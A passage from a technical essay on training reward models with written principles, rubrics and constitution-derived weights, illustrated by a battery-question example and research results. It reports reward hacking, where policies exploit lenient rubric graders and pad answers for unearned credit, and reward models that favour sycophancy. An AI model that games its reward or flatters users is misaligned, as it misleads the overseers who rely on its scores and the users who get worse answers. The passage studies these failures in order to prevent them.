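| Original model | 85.8% |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 89.5% |
| Plus writing criteria or solving the problem first | 90.1% |
| Plus sorting prompts by type | 90.8% |
| Plus examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning | 91.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on labels, and writing the criteria adds only 0.6 points. The written criteria do make errors easier to find. In one example, two answers list symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The model gives accuracy the largest weight, 40%, then marks one answer down for including vision loss, which the disease can cause by damaging the retina. The model chose the right criterion but applied it wrongly, and the training reward wouldn't correct this as long as the final verdict matched the label.

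DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 therefore address a different problem from RewardAnything. Their training rewards them for agreeing with the annotators, so they learn to put a dataset's unstated criteria into words. If the annotators preferred detailed answers, the self-written principle that best matches their preferences on the battery question will favour detail, whatever the product needs. The principles make the model's verdict easier to inspect, but the developer didn't choose them.

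More recent work supports caution about self-written criteria. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Qwen3-8B's average on five domains of RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it judged by criteria it had written itself. With criteria from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 57.0%, the same as with no criteria. A judge and a criteria writer trained for the task reached 60.8%, so training seems to matter more than writing criteria down.

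*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives self-written principles a smaller role. Its reward model ranks responses by hard rules first and uses the average score on softer principles only to break ties. About 41% of pairs were tied on the hard rules, and in those pairs the better response scored higher on the principles 58% to 59% of the time. This is only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that developers should write checkable requirements as hard rules rather than leave them to general principles.

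### What a principle leaves to the judge

No principle covers everything a reward model has to score. A principle about length doesn't cover tone, and one that calls for accuracy and warmth doesn't specify which matters more. The model fills these gaps with preferences from its own training, so even a reward model with stated criteria still applies some unstated ones.

These preferences can override a clear principle. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tests judges on pairs of responses where the criterion supplied determines which response is right. Given an explicit criterion, Qwen3 models of several sizes could choose correctly in both directions, but they were consistently and significantly less accurate when the criterion called for the response that went against the usual preference. The paper attributes this to crowd preferences absorbed in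 earlier training. RewardAnything starts from a model of the same family. Its training may have reduced this tendency, but RABench wouldn't show whether it has.

A stated principle may therefore work well for a developer with mainstream requirements, partly because the reward model would have ranked the answers the same way without it. The model is least reliable for the developers who most need a principle, those whose users want something unusual.

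Human labels are the most direct way to measure the size of this problem. *RLBFF* (2025) introduced PrincipleBench, which tests whether a reward model can apply one narrow principle as people do. Its 487 items use human annotations of specific faults, such as repetition, missing information or awkward phrasing. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares twelve judges with human preferences on five criteria, and tests whether a judge favours responses from its own model family more than annotators and other judges do. The same test would be useful for RABench, because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 judged responses from their own families.

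A judge that writes out its reasoning is much slower than a scalar model. Ranking ten responses takes one call to RewardAnything, ten to a model that scores responses separately, and up to 45 to a model such as RM-R1 that compares pairs. RewardAnything's single call may still generate 2,048 tokens, so one pass over the 31,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT could generate up to 63 million. Skipping the reasoning would save most of these tokens, but it lowered RewardAnything's score on RABench by eight points. With DeepSeek-GRM, making 32 attempts per judgement takes 32 times the computation for an average gain of one to three points.

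Long responses are another difficulty. The training settings for RewardAnything cap the input at 2,048 tokens, which leaves about 200 for each response in a list of ten. A developer whose policy writes longer answers should test lists of realistically long responses, or rank a few at a time.

### Writing a principle for a reward model

Yu and colleagues tested how the wording of a principle affects accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. The model scored 82.5% with a principle that considered only accuracy, and 81.6% with one that put accuracy first and length second. It did notably worse when the principle treated the two as equally important. The wrong answer in a hard comparison is usually the longer one, so giving length equal weight favours the wrong answer.

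Yu and colleagues also compared a vague principle of preferring good responses, a principle that listed two objectives, and one that added rules for combining them. The principle with rules gave the best result. The list of objectives did worse than the vague principle, which they attribute to the model having to balance competing goals by itself. But the list called for accurate and detailed answers, and detail again favours the incorrect response in hard comparisons. The rules also end by ranking a correct concise response above an incorrect detailed one, which is what the test measures. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reward models act on stated priorities, but weaker evidence that structure helps regardless of content.

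The battery question shows why priorities matter. Suppose the customer-service policy sometimes writes a third answer, which blames a software update and recommends a factory reset. The developer starts with a vague principle: "Good answers are accurate, helpful and concise."

| Answer | Accurate | Tells the customer what to do | Explains the mechanism | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | yes | yes | briefly | yes |
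| Detailed | yes | no | yes | no |
| Factory reset | no | yes | no | yes |

The short answer ranks first under any reading of the criteria. The criteria don't settle the order of the other two, because the detailed answer is accurate, while the false factory-reset answer is concise and looks helpful. If the reward model gives the three qualities equal weight, the factory-reset answer ranks second. A policy that rarely writes the short answer would then learn to recommend factory resets.

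The developer could replace the vague principle with this one:

> Apply these rules in order, and use a later rule only when the earlier ones leave two answers tied.
>
> 1. An answer with a false statement that could change what the customer does ranks below any answer without one.
> 2. An answer that tells the customer what to do next ranks above one that does not.
> 3. Below 80 words, ignore length. Above 80 words, the shorter answer ranks higher, but do not count safety warnings towards its length.
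>
> Ignore formatting and anything an answer claims about its own quality.

Now the short answer ranks first, the detailed one second and the factory reset last. For the research assistant, the developer keeps the first rule and the last line but replaces the other two with a rule preferring answers that explain the mechanism and cite evidence. The detailed answer then ranks first, the short one second and the factory reset still last.

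Two phrases keep the rules from being applied too literally. The rules are in strict order, with no trade-offs, so without "could change what the customer does", a useful answer with a trivial slip would rank below an empty one. Without the 80-word threshold, the reward would keep rising as answers got shorter, and an optimised policy would drop anything the first two rules don't protect. The last line applies the lesson of SALMON's self-praise test before a policy learns to earn reward by praising its own answers.

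A principle is a new part of the reward, so it needs its own test. The developer can take 200 pairs of real responses and have the reward model rank each pair with the intended principle, with no principle, and with the opposite principle. If the ranking stays the same in all three cases, the model is relying on its own preferences, even if its ranking matches the developer's. Repeating the test with several paraphrases of the principle will show whether the ranking depends on wording, which Yu and colleagues leave open. The developer can also have people rank a sample of the pairs using only the written principle. Where they disagree, the principle is probably missing a priority, which the developer can add before training. After a short training run, the same check on the policy's new responses will show what the policy has gained by exploiting omissions in the principle.

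## Scoring with rubrics and constitutions

The three-rule principle for the battery question puts its rules in strict order, so brevity cannot make up for a false statement. Most requirements have no such order. A developer may want an answer to be both clear and complete, and would accept a little less of one for enough of the other. A rubric allows this trade-off by listing separate criteria, having a language model called the grader score the response on each one, and combining the scores with a formula. With a single free-text principle, the reward model weighs the requirements itself.

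### Criteria, weights and a sum

For yes-or-no criteria, the usual formula is

reward = ( w₁·c₁ + … + w_k·c_k ) / ( w₁ + … + w_k )

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. A fault enters as a criterion that a response meets by avoiding it.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Suppose two people on the team behind a general assistant agree on four criteria for the battery question and disagree only about which of the middle two is important and which is optional.

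| Criterion | Short answer | Detailed answer | First person's weight | Second person's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no false statement | yes | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tells the user what to do | yes | no | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Explains why the cells lose capacity | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Stays under 80 words | yes | no | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With the first set of weights, the short answer scores 2.0/2.3 = 0.87 and the detailed one 1.3/2.3 = 0.57. With the second, they score 0.70 and 0.74, so the ranking reverses. Both people would accept the same list of criteria, so the list can't settle which of them is right. Suppose the reference policy writes the two answers equally often and β is 0.1. With the first set of weights, the trained policy then writes the short answer about 21 times as often as the detailed one. With the second, it writes the detailed answer about 1.5 times as often as the short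 one.

Adding a criterion can have the same effect as changing a weight. If the second person adds an optional item, "recommends a replacement battery", the short answer gets credit twice for much the same advice and scores higher again, 0.73 to 0.65. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) warns about such overlaps and about equal weights, which let several minor criteria outweigh an essential one. With equal weights on the original four criteria, the false factory-reset answer gets credit for being brief and telling the user what to do, so it ties with the detailed answer at 0.5.

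Unequal weights make this less likely but can't rule it out, because enough small credits add up to a large one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this summing step and describes related work on "false credit propagation", in which a response earns credit for later criteria even though it failed one they depend on. A developer who considers accuracy non-negotiable should therefore make it a condition for any reward.

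### Two earlier systems

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fitted the weights at OpenAI to an order that the developer had written down. They broke a safety policy into propositions such as "contains a short apology" and "criticises the user's request". A grader estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true of a response, and the weighted sum is added to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

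total reward = ordinary reward + w₁·φ₁ + … + w_N·φ_N

When the policy should refuse a request, the rules rank a brief, polite refusal first, a judgmental refusal lower and compliance last. The team had a language model write responses of each kind, so they knew the correct order without asking annotators and could fit the weights to reproduce it.

The resulting policy scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a policy trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for one trained only on helpfulness. It was about as safe as the policy trained on human labels, which refused many more harmless requests. The human labels also contained an unstated criterion. When users mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. A developer could find and delete this preference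 far more easily if it were written as a proposition than if it were spread over thousands of comparisons.

Gunjal and colleagues used a language model to write a separate rubric for every prompt, with 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the reward from these rubrics, then tested the policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

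| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating of the response | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics and reference answers each raised the score by about eight points alone, and by twelve together. HealthBench may make these policies look better than they are, because it also uses rubrics for scoring. In a separate experiment, the policies improved by up to 7% in relative terms on multiple-choice science questions, which are not scored by rubric.

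For the rubric policies in the table, the grader read all the criteria with their importance labels and gave one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum. This worked better overall than fixed weights, which Gunjal and colleagues found could be brittle. But a single rating again hides how much accuracy the grader would give up for completeness.

### From a constitution to 89 weights

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) also uses explicit weights, but applies them to a much broader list of criteria. The criteria come from Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the constitution into sections and turned each section into rubric items. Each item contains a definition, a scale with a description of every level, the passage it comes from and notes for the grader.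 One item measures how far a clever argument moves a response towards something the constitution absolutely forbids. A response that stays firm scores 0, one that makes an exception "just this once" scores 1, and one that treats the argument as decisive scores 2.

The team then revised the items over several rounds. They wanted each item to measure a single behaviour, with higher scores always meaning more of it. The item on political balance couldn't distinguish a response that argued both sides well from one that argued neither, so they replaced it with two items, one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments. They dropped deliberate underperformance because a grader can't detect it in a single response without knowing what the model is capable of.

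The full rubric has 329 items. The experiments used 89 of them, chosen because their scores varied enough in at least one of the four test settings or because the team planned to adjust them.

To fit the weights, the team asked a language model to read the whole constitution and pick the best of several responses, then the best of those remaining, and so on until it had ranked them all. If r is the weighted sum of a response's 89 scores, the fit assumes that

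P(y is picked next) = exp( r(y) ) / ( sum of exp(r) over all the responses still remaining )

When only two responses are left, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The team repeated the procedure for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, using about 800 rankings for each. The same model scored the items, ranked the responses and was later fine-tuned. The preference labels therefore come from a language model's reading of the constitution, not from human judgements.

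Gaebler and colleagues don't report accuracy on rankings held out from the fit, so it remains unclear how well the fitted reward predicts preferences. Instead, they compare its scores with those of five ordinary reward models. On requests where helpfulness conflicts with safety, the Gemma and Qwen versions agreed with the ordinary models about as closely as those models agreed with each other. The GPT-OSS version agreed less, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was generally lower in the other three settings. The comparison also used the same responses that the weights were fitted to. It shows that the rankings are plausible, but not that a developer could replace an ordinary reward model without losing accuracy. In the nearest available test on human labels, Movva and colleagues' readable features did clearly worse than a fine-tuned reward model.

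The paper's main evidence that the weights can be used to control a model's behaviour comes from fine-tuning. The team changed a weight, used the new reward to choose the best of several prepared responses to each of about 1,000 prompts per setting, and fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved all three models to the right, including on seven groups of political topics excluded from training. Raising the weights on helpfulness made responses more helpful but also more harmful. Developers can therefore adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without collecting new labels.

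### A positive weight on sycophancy

Claude's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. Yet the fitted weight on the sycophancy item was positive for Gemma, so the reward rose when a response shifted towards the user's opinion. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

The item's first version measured features such as praise, which may be deserved. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response and checks whether the judgement has changed. If the model gives a poem five out of five when the user says they like it, and three when the user expresses no view, its rating has moved two points towards what the user wants to hear.

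A positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma favoured agreeableness. In a regression with 88 other items, the weight may reflect some other quality of those responses that no item measured. Either way, the effect on training is the same, because the reward increases with sycophancy. An ordinary reward model could reward sycophancy too, but without a single number where people could see it.

Gaebler and colleagues then subtracted a penalty:

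new reward = fitted reward − b · σ · ( sycophancy + performative independence )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the original reward and b sets the strength of the penalty. The second item measures bending away from the user's opinion, so that a model can't avoid the penalty by being contrary. The team had each model rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. It also reduced the difference for written arguments, although training had used only poems and maths solutions. Some difference remained even under the strongest penalty, partly because the grader's scores contain errors.

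The team also tried to prevent such weights by refitting the reward so that desirable behaviours could get only zero or positive weights and undesirable ones only zero or negative weights. The two items on political arguments were left unconstrained. The results were similar to those from the unconstrained fit, and adding the penalty reduced the difference in ratings again. The constraint alone is weaker than a penalty because it prevents a positive weight on sycophancy, but a weight of zero does nothing to make the policy less sycophantic.

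Both corrections could also push the policy towards some other bias. Lamparth and colleagues describe this risk for both rubric scores and ordinary reward models. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following did not consistently decline as the penalty grew, but these tests would not detect a change in how long or confident the responses were. The team also chose responses from a fixed pool, which optimises against a reward much less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

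### Gender bias in the labels

In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels. A model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person. The first was from an occupation in which at least 90% of workers are women, and the second from one in which at most 10% are. The team varied only the person's name and pronouns. When the preferred recommendation went against the gender stereotype, they reversed the label with probability q, raising q in steps from 0 to 1.

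As q rose, policies trained with ordinary reward models made many more stereotyped recommendations. The bias carried over to film recommendations, which had not been part of training. Policies trained with the rubric reward hardly changed, with or without the constraint on signs.

The discrimination item explains much of the difference. It measures how much a recommendation changes, regardless of direction, when the grader removes the person's gender from the prompt. A weight on this item can penalise or reward unequal treatment, but it can't favour recommending nursing to women over men. The reward can learn that stereotype only if another item correlates with it.

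The comparison is somewhat unequal. The team fine-tuned the ordinary reward models only on 400 hiring pairs with corrupted labels, whereas the rubric fit used 200 such pairs plus about 600 untouched rankings from the other settings. Those rankings may have kept the weights from shifting much. The limit that keeps a rubric from expressing bad preferences also keeps it from expressing good ones that no item covers.

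### Who chooses the criteria and the weights

Another model might have divided the same constitution into different rubric items, and the 240 inactive items cover behaviour that the final reward ignores. To measure the effect of such choices, a developer can have two people or two models independently write rubrics from the same document, then rank the same 200 pairs with each rubric. Where the rankings disagree, the writer's preferences decided the outcome. If the developer has human labels, they can also check whether adding an ordinary reward model's score to the rubric scores improves prediction on held-out pairs. A large improvement means that annotators used a criterion the rubric lacks.

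Defenders of rubrics reply that people can at least read and edit the criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a preference between two responses can be derived from their rubric scores, but the preference alone doesn't show which criteria either response met. Both points are sound, but they concern detecting badly chosen criteria, which still requires someone to check the rubric.

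*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes checking a rubric's weights by asking a panel of experts how necessary each criterion is and computing the rank correlation between their ratings and the weights. A negative correlation means that the rubric tends to give more credit for less necessary criteria. A developer without a panel can vary the weights within a range that colleagues find reasonable and count how many pairs of responses change order, as the pair for the battery question would.

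A criterion's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. If two graded criteria have equal weights, but the policy's responses range from 0.1 to 0.9 on one and from 0.48 to 0.52 on the other, the first will decide almost every ranking. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) therefore treats the weights and the way scores are combined as separate choices. Its method limits each score to the range between the typical low and high values for the group of responses being compared.

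People usually defend explicit weights by saying that a developer can quickly change one and predict the effect. The steering results support this for politics and helpfulness, but they cover only a few of the 89 weights.

### How the grader reads a criterion

The short battery answer says that lithium-ion cells wear out with use. A lenient grader might count this as explaining why the cells lose capacity. The short answer would then meet all four criteria and score 1.0 under the second set of weights, ahead of the detailed answer's 0.74. This reading would reverse the ranking, although the criteria and weights are the same.

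Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a policy exploits such leniency. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they asked three frontier models whether the response met the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. The table shows the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three models judged unmet.

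| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the policy's new gains were credit it hadn't earned. The errors fell into three groups of similar size: the grader accepted part of a multi-part requirement, credited something the response only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. Both graders made these errors in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

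A second grader from another model family can detect the problem if it rescores a sample at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a check that needs no second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. This gap normally shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the three frontier models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

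The main response is to use a better grader and ask it narrower questions. Mu and colleagues found that language models classify single propositions more accurately than they apply a whole policy, and that accuracy rose from 44% with their smallest grader to 94% with their largest. This approach works less well for some criteria. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that tone and helpfulness are harder to judge reliably than format or length, but an ordinary weighted sum of scores ignores the difference.

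### Longer answers and what the rubric omits

Even a perfect grader can't enforce a criterion that isn't in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 of their prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the absence of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The shares in HealthBench's rubrics were 76.1% and 22.5%. The imbalance is understandable, because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

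Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for making no false statements. An extra paragraph that supplies two of the facts and one false claim gains two points and loses one. Further false claims don't lower the score, because the response has already lost the only point that depends on them.

Under the stronger grader, the medical policy's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The share of presence criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The three frontier models then rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

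| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric to judge, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they judged without it.

Among answers to the same prompt, meeting more presence criteria correlated with greater length (0.53), while meeting absence criteria was unrelated to length. Longer answers contained more false claims mainly because they contained more claims, and the error rate hardly changed. The grader also affected length. With the same rubrics, medical answers grew 4.1-fold under the weak grader and 2.8-fold under the stronger one.

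The judges without the rubric also had criteria, which were to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several errors. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original policy, and no people compared the answers. It is therefore uncertain how much worse patients would find the trained policy, though its answers clearly became bloated.

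People can detect omissions in a rubric by comparing answers from different checkpoints without seeing the rubric, as they would for an ordinary reward model. If answers keep getting longer after people stop preferring the longer ones, the rubric is missing something.

Defenders of rubrics answer that a missing criterion is easier to repair than a missing preference. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training. It also describes Rubric Dropout, an earlier method that leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that the policy isn't always optimising the same list. Dropout should make it harder to exploit any single criterion, but it can't add a missing one. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting the criteria, adding new ones for specific faults and updating the rubric as the policy changes, though they tested none of these. They also didn't train a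 policy on an ordinary reward model for comparison, so their results don't show whether rubrics lead to more padding than preference labels do.
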